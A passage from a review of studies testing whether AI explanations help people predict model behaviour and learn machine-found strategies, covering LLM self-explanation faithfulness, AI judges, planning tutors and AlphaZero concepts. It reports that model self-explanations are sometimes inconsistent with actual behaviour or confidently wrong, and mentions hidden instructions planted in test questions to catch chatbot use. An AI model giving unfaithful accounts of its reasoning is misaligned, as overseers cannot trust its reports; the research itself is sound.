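One of their examples shows why an accurate explanation can fail on a counterfactual question. The model had labelled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's explanation gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that prediction, but people needed to know what the model would predict without the word. The altered version replaced it with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's output became negative. Only 7 of 13 responses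 were right after the explanations, and no explanation method improved accuracy over the first round.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its prediction. LIME and the composite explanations got the best ratings on both kinds of data, although the composite ones did not clearly improve people's predictions. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The ratings may therefore carry little or no information, and on their own they would have been a poor guide to which explanations helped.

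### Changing the output without being able to predict it

People in the forward test complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned from the examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, responded by giving a test question after every two training examples. They also let participants experiment on the model. The 173 online workers first guessed whether a model had classed a hotel review as genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, and watched its output change as they typed. Each person tried about 225 versions of the reviews over 90 minutes. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered to the model.

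One of the models was a very simple one that gives each word a weight and classifies a review by the total. People who saw the weights during their training correctly predicted its classifications 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. For BERT, a larger language model fine-tuned for the same task, the control group scored 57.1% and the four groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. None of these differences is significant. The scores include guesses from early in training, before participants had seen many explanations, so they may understate what people had learned by the end.

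The result was different when people edited reviews to change BERT's verdict. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weight model to imitate BERT, then showed one group the simple model's highlights and the twenty words it most associated with each verdict. On test reviews without this help, the group's edits flipped BERT's verdict 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the control group. Highlights from LIME and another standard explanation method produced no such gain.

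These people had learned something about the model that the prediction test did not detect. Editing a review to shift the verdict requires knowing only a few words that push it one way. Predicting the verdict requires weighing those words against all the others, which is hard to do by eye even when the model only adds up the words' weights. A low prediction score can therefore mean that people learned nothing, or that they learned how individual words affect the verdict but could not combine the effects. Including some editing questions helps distinguish these two cases.

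### Measuring explanations written by language models

Highlights and weights describe a calculation, but a language model can also write its own reasons in ordinary sentences. People find these easier to follow, but they may have little to do with how the model answers the next question. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to find there.

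To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten altered questions for each explanation. People then said what the explanation implied the model would answer, or that it implied nothing. The main score is simulation precision:

precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C* is the set of altered questions that a person could answer from the explanation, and |C*| is the number of questions in it. For each such question x′, h(x′) is the person's prediction and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, so precision is the share of matches.

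An explanation could get perfect precision by covering almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure simulation generality:

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of questions in C*

where α is the similarity of two questions, for example the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question scores close to 0.

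Suppose a Nim program explains its move from (3, 4, 5) by saying that it always leaves a balanced position. The examiner asks a learner what the program will play from (2, 5, 6), (3, 4, 6), (4, 7) and (1, 4, 5). The last position has no balancing move, so the explanation implies nothing about it and C* contains only the other three. For these, the learner predicts 5 to 4, 3 to 2 and 7 to 4. The program has a bug and plays a different move from (2, 5, 6), so precision is 2/3. Generality is one minus the average similarity between positions, measured here by shared heap sizes instead of words. The first two positions in C* share one size out of five, the last two share one out of four, and the other pair shares none. The average similarity is 0.15, so generality is 0.85.

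Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before answering or justified the answer afterwards. When they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does detect bad explanations.

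A precision of 80% is weak evidence that the explanations helped people predict the models' answers, because nobody made predictions without them for comparison. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the altered questions were about as hard, someone who ignored the explanation and always gave the right answer would have matched the model about 76% of the time.

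The measure is more informative when used to compare explanations. Chen and colleagues had people rate how plausible each explanation was, and the ratings barely correlated with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, since their ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the model any more predictable.

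### How the choice of altered questions changes the result

The score also depends on who writes the altered questions and how. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of writing them for StrategyQA. Three language models wrote one set each, and the other four sets followed fixed rules. One rule swapped a key term for a related one ("a car" became "a sports car"), another changed a quantity ("all birds" became "some birds"), a third added background facts, and the fourth reversed an assumption in the question. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they had people predict with and without the explanation.

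Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But the explanations made them much more confident in their predictions, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

| How the questions were altered | Without explanation | With explanation |
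|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Term swapped | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% |

A researcher using only questions with added facts could have reported a six-point gain, while one using only GPT-3.5's questions would have reported a two-point loss. With 100 predictions in each row, neither figure is reliable, but the question types differ greatly in difficulty. People had little room to improve where they already scored 82%. On reversed assumptions they did worse than chance, which suggests they were applying a consistent but wrong idea of how GPT-4 would react.

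The participants' written reasons explain some of this. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the answer to the follow-up question also depended on. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, the explanation gave people no basis for a prediction. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. An examiner should therefore decide which changes matter in practice, write questions for each and report the scores separately, because an average over convenient questions may hide the changes whose effects people can't predict.

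A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive, and that asking a model to explain itself can lower its accuracy. The examiner should therefore ask each question many times to build the answer key, using the same instructions that produced the answer the model explained. If the model plays 3 to 1 on 18 runs out of 30, a learner who predicts something else has made only a small mistake. In such cases, learners could give probabilities instead of naming one move.

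### AI models as stand-ins for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly give the explanation to another AI model and check whether it predicts better. Chen and colleagues measured how closely such a model matches people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well (0.486) as people agreed with each other (0.504). On a task about which of two replies readers would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly better (0.296) than they agreed with each other (0.265), but this is a low standard because the people agreed so little.

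Hong and Roth found much weaker agreement between their AI judge and people. The two made the same yes/no prediction about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference may come from the tasks. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge what a text implies, which is close to what language models do well, whereas Hong and Roth asked people to guess what a model would say, with or without a text that settled the answer.

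The AI judges' results also greatly overstated how much people gained from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for Hong and Roth's weaker judge and about 15 for the stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is inexact because the judges saw explanations from three models and the people saw only GPT-4's. Some of the judges' gain may also come from answering more often. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added facts. That is worse than guessing on a yes/no question, so the researchers probably counted unanswered questions as wrong. Someone relying on the judges would still have concluded that these explanations work well.

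Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that self-explanations from every model they tested helped other AI models predict that model's behavior. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and with explanations from the best models, the predictors avoided about a third of the mistakes they had made without them. The conclusion stayed the same when the predictors or the prompts were changed.

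Karvonen, Ong and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They built a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to discover the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given code containing randomNum(max, min) and got the range of values wrong in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters a and b. Predictors then had to say whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, using either the original exchange alone or the exchange and the model's own explanation.

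Explanations from ordinary models did not help any of the five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on the results of such investigations to explain their own behaviour by naming its causes and the edits that would reveal them. These explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, and they helped the weakest predictors but hurt the strongest. Weak predictors learn little from the original exchange, so even unreliable advice helps them, whereas bad advice can mislead strong predictors that would otherwise have predicted well.

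Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Mayne and colleagues had models explain decisions about rows in a table, where the possible reasons are a short list of columns. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, where almost any phrase could be the cause. Hase and Bansal also found their largest gain on tabular data, which fits this explanation. An unfamiliar strategy is probably closer to the open-ended case, unless a few variables can describe the situations it applies to, as heap sizes do in Nim.

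An explanation may also improve an AI predictor's accuracy by helping it with the task, without teaching it anything about the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with questions about short passages. Step-by-step reasoning from a model raised the rate at which a judge exactly predicted that model's answers by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5. But reasoning from one model, Llama, also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which is enough for any careful reader to answer a follow-up question about the office's founding.

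The same check would work with people. If an explanation of one Nim program improves their predictions of a different program just as much, they have learned about Nim or good play in general. The examiner may want that, but it gives no reason to trust these people to supervise the first program.

An AI stand-in also avoids much of what makes learning hard for people. It can see the whole explanation as it answers, so the test is not unaided, and it doesn't get tired or forget earlier examples. It may also know the subject already. A language model playing a beginner at Nim has very likely read the solution. People learned nothing from the explanations of faulty circuits, yet AI judges rated those explanations highly. A stand-in is still useful for trying out questions, for instance to find those the explanation isn't relevant to. The results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest using several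 predictors of different strengths, since the verdict could depend on which one is used. Measuring how much people learn requires testing people, ideally with results for beginners and experts reported separately.

### Labelling new examples of a machine's concept

Sometimes people need to predict a category that the AI uses but they have no word for. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that language models should teach people such concepts in conversation, adapting to what each learner already knows. They build on work that adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for one of its own concepts, such as its notion of a good answer, which may differ from ours. In their imagined example, a chess system teaches a player a concept called "super_chess_37" using puzzles chosen for that player.

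They expect evaluation to be difficult because every conversation goes differently and the learner's replies shape the explanation. They think AI models could play the learner's part to some extent, but that measures of what people can do afterwards remain essential. A labelling test suits this situation well because every learner gets the same new examples at the end, however the conversation went, and says which of them fall under the concept.

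Suppose a Nim program labels balanced positions "calm". After the lesson, the learner sorts new positions into calm and not calm. The examiner should include a position with heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which is calm although no two heaps are equal, and one with heaps of 3, 3 and 5, which has two equal heaps but is not calm. Otherwise a learner who thinks "calm" means "has two equal heaps" might pass.

The proportion of calm positions in the test also matters. If the examiner picks three heaps of one to seven objects at random, only about 12% of the positions are calm, so someone who always answers "not calm" scores about 88%. If half the positions are calm, that person scores 50%.

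Labelling a position is easier than predicting a move, because people only have to recognise the concept, not work out how to use it. A learner may label every position correctly and still not know that a player should aim to leave calm positions for the opponent. The examiner can check for this by asking what the label is useful for, or by asking the learner to predict the winner each time they label a position.

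### Predicting a choice without knowing its result

All of these experiments score people's predictions against a model's output. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, the model mislabeled half of the inputs, so a participant with a perfect score would have mislabeled them too. That score would not show whether the participant knew what a model's choices lead to, and a film-review label has no consequences for people to predict.

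A strategy has consequences, often several moves later. To test whether people understand both the strategy and its consequences, the examiner can ask what the program will play in each position and who will win after that.

Positions in which the program blunders are especially useful for testing whether people can predict what follows. Suppose a bug makes the program reduce the 2 to 1 from the position 2, 5, 6. Two learners predict this move, but one expects the program to win, while the other says that the opponent can now win by reducing the 6 to 4. They would get the same score if they were marked only on predicting the program's move.

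## Testing whether people can use the strategy in new cases

A person may predict a program's move and see that it loses, yet be unable to find a better move alone. Examiners test for that ability by asking people to act in situations the explanation did not cover. Psychologists call applying a lesson in a new situation "transfer". In near transfer, people use a strategy on new cases of the same kind. In far transfer, they use it in a setting that looks different but has the same structure.

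### Building near and far transfer questions

Suppose the explanation of Nim used heaps of 3, 4 and 5. Heaps of 2, 6 and 7 then test near transfer, because only the numbers have changed. Three of the fifteen legal moves win: 2 to 1, 6 to 5 and 7 to 4. But the rival rule "cut the smallest heap to 1" also gives 2 to 1. The examiner can detect people using that rule by asking for all the winning moves, or by forbidding any move in the heap of 2.

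To test far transfer, the examiner can replace the heaps with coins on squares 3, 4 and 5 of a numbered strip. On each turn, a player slides one coin any number of squares towards square 0. Coins may pass each other or share a square, and whoever makes the last move wins. Sliding a coin from 3 to 1 is equivalent to reducing a heap from 3 to 1, so this is still Nim. The chance level is also the same, since every move in one version has a counterpart in the other.

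However, these squares repeat the numbers from the lesson, so a learner who remembers only "3 to 1" could still get full marks. Placing the coins on squares 4, 7 and 9 avoids this problem. The only winning move is then 9 to 3, and a learner who cuts the smallest number to 1 or tries to make two numbers equal will miss it. If half the learners get 4, 7 and 9 as heaps and the other half get them as coins, the difference between the two groups' scores measures how much the disguise lowers performance.

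A learner can fail the coin question by not noticing that it is Nim, or by noticing and still not finding the move. To distinguish these failures, the examiner can ask the question once without comment, then tell the learner that the coins work like heaps and ask again. Learners who succeed only after the hint know the strategy but did not recognise where it applied. The score without the hint is usually the one that matters in practice, because learners will have to notice the resemblance themselves.

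Some new cases look familiar but require people to adapt what they learned. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri included such a case in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a virtual kitchen game to study machine-derived tips. The player assigns burger-making tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who differ in skill, and finds out how long each one takes only by assigning the work. In one scenario all three are available, and in the other the chef is missing, so a player who has learned who should do what must reassign the chef's tasks. The researchers chose a game for which they could compute the best policy, so they can compare players' decisions with it in both scenarios.

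### One strategy in circuits, water pipes and lists

In their trial on faulty circuits, Ai and colleagues taught one strategy and tested it in three settings. In each circuit, current flows from batteries through numbered gates to a lightbulb, and exactly one gate is faulty. To test a circuit, people supply power at a cable of their choice. The fault lies before that cable if the bulb lights up and after it if the bulb stays dark. The best first test divides the suspect gates most evenly, because it rules out about half of them whatever the result.

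People can use the same strategy to find a clog in a network of water pipes by measuring the pressure at different points. Each part of the pipe network corresponds to a part of a circuit. They can also use the strategy to find a number in an ordered list, which corresponds to a circuit with all its gates in a row. New circuits test near transfer, while pipes and lists test far transfer. However, anyone who has played a number-guessing game may already know to start in the middle of a list.

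The score for each answer depended on how evenly the chosen test divided the suspects. If the smaller of the two groups contains a fraction p of them, the information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, an even split gives 1 bit, a split of two and six gives 0.81, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54. Mediocre choices therefore score well. Someone who picked the two-and-six split every time would score 81%, which leaves little room for a good explanation to improve the score.

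A program called Hopper learned the strategy in five stages, each from a single circuit, and wrote it as short logic programs. Language models then translated these programs into plain English and summarised them. AI judges scored the summaries, people examined the top quarter, and the researchers picked one summary for each lesson.

The lessons taught people to identify the gates that power only one bulb, then to work out which gates a test would clear, and finally to compare two ways of looking for a fault. Everyone saw whether their answers were right. In each lesson, the two groups with explanations also read a text and saw highlights on the diagrams, so any benefit could have come from the text or the highlights. Afterwards, everyone answered five questions in each setting, beginning with circuits. The researchers also planted hidden instructions in some questions, which would appear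 only if someone pasted the page into a chatbot. Any unaided test that people take at home needs a check like this.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who averaged more than two minutes per question. Among the remaining 144, scores did not differ significantly between self-study, AI-written explanations and short expert-written ones on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With 40 people in self-study and 62 reading AI-written explanations, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations from the AI-written explanations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also provides little evidence about far transfer. The explanations had no measurable effect even on circuits, so there was no measured benefit to carry over to pipes and lists.

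Ai and colleagues then looked for subgroups that had benefited. They split people by their performance on the first trial into 56 high scorers and 88 low scorers. Among the high scorers, those given the expert's explanations scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046), and about 1.0 higher than those given AI-written explanations (p = 0.038). High scorers given AI-written explanations did not do significantly better than those who studied alone (p = 0.75).

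When participants were split further by reading time, the expert's explanations also seemed to help with lists, but only among high scorers who read slowly (p = 0.046). With water pipes, high scorers who read quickly did better on the harder questions with the explanations than with self-study, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

The researchers rightly call these results exploratory. The group that benefits differs from one setting to the next. The subgroups are also tiny. If high scorers were spread evenly, about 16 of them studied alone, and about eight of those were slow readers. Ai and colleagues also describe only trials that came after the lessons, so the score they used to sort people may already reflect what the explanations had taught, which could bias the comparison. A new experiment could fix this by measuring ability before the lessons and naming the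 subgroup in advance.

### Why the AI-written explanations may have failed

Ai and colleagues blame complexity, which fits their earlier idea of a cognitive window. For the last lesson, the expert told people in 38 words to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The AI-written explanation took more than 300 words and introduced four named tools, including a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", which learners had to keep track of to arrive at the same rule.

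The AI-written explanation for the second lesson also seems to contain a mistake. Every test clears either the gates after the cable, if the bulb lights up, or the gates before it, if the bulb stays dark. But the explanation describes one group as possibly faulty "regardless of C's test outcome", where C is the point being tested. A learner who believed this would think a test could clear only the other group, and would have no reason to split the gates evenly. Ai and colleagues had checked this explanation and judged it correct, after rejecting other highly rated ones that ignored the structure of the circuit. If the mistake confused people, shortening the text would not have been enough.

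Self-study may also have been unusually effective. Before the circuit questions, everyone saw a worked example in which either of two tests would leave just two suspects, whatever the result. The example included the reason these were the best tests, so the group that was supposed to work out the strategy alone had already seen much of it.

The AI judges' ratings did not predict these results. The judges rated the AI-written explanations above those that a single model wrote directly, and above the hand-made templates from the Island Game and the fruit-sorting study. Yet the Island Game templates had measurably helped people, and the explanations the judges preferred had not. The judges did not rate the expert's texts from the trial, which they saw only as examples of good answers. They also gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation based on counting the gates along a single path,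 a method that can pick the wrong test in a circuit with branches.

### Tutors that correct each step of planning

Falk Lieder's research group has had more success with a different teaching method. An algorithm finds a good planning strategy, and a computer tutor trains people to follow it by correcting them as they practise. The tutor shows people what they should have done but doesn't explain why.

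*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which a player moves a spider through a web in three steps, gaining or losing money at each stop. The game hides the amounts, but the player can reveal any of them for $1 each before moving. The first stop changes the total by at most $4 and the last by up to $48. The best strategy is to check the possible last stops first and, if one is worth $48, stop looking and go there.

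Because players plan by clicking, the tutor can mark each step of their planning as well as the route they finally choose. It calculates how much a click costs the player compared with the best available option:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Here b is what the player knows so far, c is the click, and c′ ranges over all the options, including setting off. Q is the player's expected winnings, after paying for all clicks, from taking that option and planning perfectly from then on. After a bad click, the tutor highlights the stops the player should have inspected and makes the player wait, with longer waits for larger losses.

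In the first three experiments, people practised for ten rounds and then played 20 rounds without the tutor. One comparison group practised without feedback, and another received feedback only on the direction of the first move. Callaway and colleagues put the scores from all their tests on one scale:

relative score = 100 × (s − s_random) / (s_best − s_random)

where s is the player's score, s_random is the average for choosing routes at random and s_best is the average for the best strategy, or a close approximation to it. The table gives the averages for the original game and three transfer tests.

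| Unaided test | Trained by the tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three-step game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The tutor's advantage lasted a day. About 84% of people returned for the delayed test, and the share was similar in all three groups, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the result. The rise from 74.6 to 81.2 does not mean that anyone improved overnight, because different people took part in each experiment.

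Flight planning is a near transfer test. Routes are longer, information is more expensive and the amounts vary differently, but players still click on a map and the end points still matter most. The road trip differs much more from the original game. Players have to find a cheap route to any city with an airport, and they look up hotel prices by typing city names into a slow search engine. Prices vary much more in the airport cities than elsewhere, so the best strategy is again to check the possible destinations first.

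The tutor's benefit over practice without feedback was much smaller on the road trip, at 0.18 standard deviations compared with 0.44 in flight planning. On the road trip, people trained by the tutor also did not differ significantly from those who had received feedback on their moves. Almost everyone trained by the tutor had learned to inspect end points first in the spider game, but on the road trip they checked an airport city first in only 46% of rounds, compared with 39% for people who had practised without feedback.

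The effect was modest even though people received a strong hint. Before the road trip task, Callaway and colleagues told them that the spider game was a metaphor for life and asked what they had learned from it. They then asked how the lesson could help someone plan a road trip. The experiment therefore does not show how many people would have noticed the connection on their own. The researchers regard the result as an upper limit on the effect to expect in everyday life, because people could guess that two tasks in the same experiment were related.

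*The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition* reports a similar pattern, though it covers AI tutoring in education rather than strategies discovered by machines. Gains were clearest on new problems within the same skill, and weak after a change of topic or a delay.

The strategy in the spider game was also only somewhat unfamiliar. People who practised without feedback inspected an end point first in 66% of test rounds, compared with 98% for those trained by the tutor. Part of the tutor's effect was therefore to make people more consistent in using a strategy many had already found. Callaway and colleagues report that people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it was not especially effective, which suggests they had learned a routine rather than the structure that made it work.

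### Small practice versions and full-size demonstrations

In Callaway and colleagues' flight-planning test, practice on a small problem helped people with a larger one. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) found no such benefit in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, which used a still larger flight map with ten destinations, each four to six steps away. The value of a stop again varied more towards the end of the route.

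One group watched ten demonstrations on the full map, some of which showed only part of the strategy. They saw the tutor inspect destinations, choose one and then plan how to get there. On the test, they averaged 204 points per round, compared with 177 for people who had practised alone. A second group received step-by-step corrections on a three-step version and averaged 167, which was not significantly different from practising alone. A third group watched demonstrations on a map with two destinations and did not benefit either.

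Demonstrations on the full map may have helped because they taught the strategy better or because they got people used to the map they would be tested on, and the study can't separate these explanations. The study is also weaker evidence against training on small versions than it seems, because each group had only about 40 people. With groups that small, it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one Callaway and colleagues found in flight planning.

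A second experiment suggests that the content of the demonstrations mattered. On this map, every route passed through an airport with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. The best strategy was to choose a destination, inspect the risky airport on the way and switch destinations if it showed the loss. People who watched demonstrations of this strategy lost an average of 27 points per round. Those who watched a similar strategy without the switching lost 94, about the same as the 103 lost by people who saw no demonstrations.

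Even the successful group had only partly learned the strategy, since the algorithm that discovered it gained an average of 51 points on problems of this type. The average loss of 27 points could have occurred because people forgot to inspect the risky airport, inspected it too late, or found the loss and went ahead anyway. The examiner has to look at their clicks to tell which.

### Scoring the steps as well as the result

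Scores can rise without many people adopting the strategy. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues changed the spider game so that all stops varied equally and the best strategy was much harder to see. The tutor raised the average score from 59 to 77, but the share of planning that followed a sophisticated strategy resembling the best one rose only from 0.6% to 16.8%.

Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, found an even larger gap between results and steps. Their flight map had 60 airports, and inspecting an airport gave only a rough estimate of its value, so inspecting it again could be worthwhile. The tutor combined demonstrations with corrected practice, starting with eight airports and working up to 60. Of the 330 people recruited, 293 remained after exclusions.

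| Group | Median score | Median agreement with the strategy's steps | Learned to plan from the destination back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the tutor | 22.7 | 32% | 71% |
| Dummy tutor | 14.1 | 25% | 43% |
| Practice alone | 11.5 | 12% | 16% |

People trained by the tutor did about as well as the algorithm, which scored 22.4 on the same problems, although only about a third of their steps matched the algorithm's. Most had learned to start with the destinations, where a good choice makes the biggest difference. Their most common mistake was to inspect destinations for too long, which lowered their scores only slightly because each inspection took off about 0.05 points. Few learned to reinspect an airport when it was worthwhile, and the median agreement on this was zero in every group.

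The dummy tutor showed random demonstrations and gave random feedback, while letting people see the same kind of map. Even so, the share of people who planned back from the destination rose from 16% to 43%, although their scores did not improve significantly. If the researchers had compared the real tutor only with practice alone, they would have credited it with a rise of 55 percentage points, about half of which also occurred with the dummy tutor.

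*Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) used the same approach for a problem based on a real decision at an Iranian financial institution. The player chooses one of five projects and can first buy up to five ratings. For each rating, one of six experts judges one project on one of six criteria. The experts differ in reliability, and the criteria differ in importance.

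The algorithm's strategy is short enough to write down:

1. Ask one of the two most reliable experts to rate a project on the most important criterion.
2. If the rating is below the maximum of 5, ask the same expert about another project.
3. If it is 5, ask the other reliable expert for a second opinion on the same project.
4. If that rating is also 5, choose the project. Otherwise, go back to the first expert and try another project.

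Heindrich and Lieder randomly assigned 301 people to the tutor, a dummy tutor that gave random feedback, or practice alone. After ten practice rounds, everyone took ten rounds without help. Agreement with the strategy's steps was 43% in the tutor group, compared with 27% in the dummy tutor group (a difference of 0.56 standard deviations) and 25% in the practice-only group (0.58 standard deviations). Because the dummy tutor helped so little, extra attention and being corrected probably do not explain the improvement.

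A breakdown of the steps shows where the teaching worked.

| Step | Trained by the tutor | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a reliable expert | 73% | 43% |
| Starts with the most important criterion | 64% | 43% |
| Starts with both | 56% | 33% |
| Moves to another project after a rating below 5 | 65% | 65% |
| Gets a second opinion after a rating of 5 | 11% | 7% |

The tutor taught many people whom to ask and what to ask about, but it made no difference to whether they moved on after a poor rating. Very few sought a second opinion after a top rating. Neither the average agreement of 43% nor the improvement in scores shows that people learned only parts of the strategy. A manager relying on people with this training would want to know that they may choose a project because one expert rated it highly.

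Heindrich and Lieder report the 11% as a share of test trials, but it is unclear whether they counted only trials in which the first expert had given a 5. If they also counted other trials, the figure is low partly because top ratings were uncommon. An examiner should divide the number of times people took a step by the number of times the strategy called for it.

People captured much less of the available benefit in this task than in flight planning. On a scale where choosing ratings at random scores 0, people trained by the tutor scored 0.33 and the algorithm's strategy scored 1.17. One likely reason is that a player can buy only five ratings, so each wasted one matters, whereas extra inspections on the flight map cost very little. Partial learning may therefore be good enough for one task but inadequate for another, even when people follow the strategy about equally closely in both.

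Agreement with the strategy is not a complete measure either, because people can depart from it without getting worse results. In Nim, for example, a position can have several winning moves. The examiner should accept every equally good step, and check whether unusual steps lead to worse results before counting them as mistakes.

To score steps in Nim, the examiner can ask players to show their working. If the heaps are again 4, 7 and 9, the powers with odd counts are 8 and 2, so the player should remove the 8 from the heap of 9 and add a 2, leaving 3. Someone who removes the 8 but forgets to add the 2 will leave 1 and lose against a good opponent. A test that records only the move gives this player the same zero as someone who guessed wrong, although the player needs help with only one step.

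### Why some lessons worked and others did not

The five studies differ in what they taught, how they taught it and what they compared it with.

| Study | Method of teaching | Comparison | Result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Written explanations in three short lessons | Same lessons with feedback but no explanations | No measurable benefit |
| Callaway and colleagues | Correction of each planning step | Practice with no feedback, or feedback on moves | Clear near transfer, small far transfer |
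| Consul and colleagues | Demonstrations | Practice alone, or training on smaller maps | Benefit from demonstrations on the full map |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Demonstrations and corrected practice | Dummy tutor, or practice alone | Scores as good as the algorithm's |
| Heindrich and Lieder | Corrected practice | Dummy tutor, or practice alone | Better scores, but far below the algorithm's |

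Practice and demonstrations may teach strategies better than words do, but the studies do not isolate this effect from other differences. People in the planning experiments had about ten rounds of training, while those in the circuit trial had three short lessons. The planning strategies also had a simple core that people could use at once, such as looking at the destinations first, whereas dividing a branching circuit into two groups takes several steps before it helps.

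The strength of these results also depends on the comparison groups. In the circuit trial, the self-study group learned whether its answers were right and saw a worked example. In most of the planning experiments, people who practised alone received no corrections, which made it easier for the tutor to outperform them. The dummy tutors are a stricter comparison in some ways, but they gave random feedback, which a sensible teacher without the algorithm would not do. All four planning studies come from overlapping teams that include Lieder, so independent replications would make their results more convincing.

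In one experiment, Callaway and colleagues tested the two parts of their tutor's feedback separately and together, with about 104 people in each group. People who only saw what the best strategy would have done scored 71.8, and those who only had to wait after mistakes scored 77.7. Neither score differed significantly from the 75.8 for practice without feedback, whereas people who received both parts scored 87.5. Accurate, brief information was therefore not enough by itself in this game. People may have paid more attention to it when mistakes also made them wait.

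A fairer comparison of explanation and practice would teach the same strategy both ways, for the same length of time. In Nim, one group could read about balanced positions, another could play with a tutor that corrects each move, and a third could split its time equally between the two. All three groups would then play with new heaps and, without a hint, with the coins on the strip. Corrected practice might well produce the best scores on heaps. If the readers did better with the coins, it would suggest that knowing why balance wins helped them recognise the game in its new form.

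## Testing experts on concepts taken from AI systems

Lieder's tutors taught strategies for games that the researchers had designed, and the learners had no special skill at them. An AI system may also find a strategy that is new to the best people in a field. Testing whether experts can learn it requires those people, and there may be only a few of them.

The best-known study of this kind took its strategies from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave,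 all of whom have held a world championship title of some kind.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to estimate who is winning and which moves are promising. The search then tries many possible continuations and chooses a move.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that its search explored and rejected. They then solve this problem:

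minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

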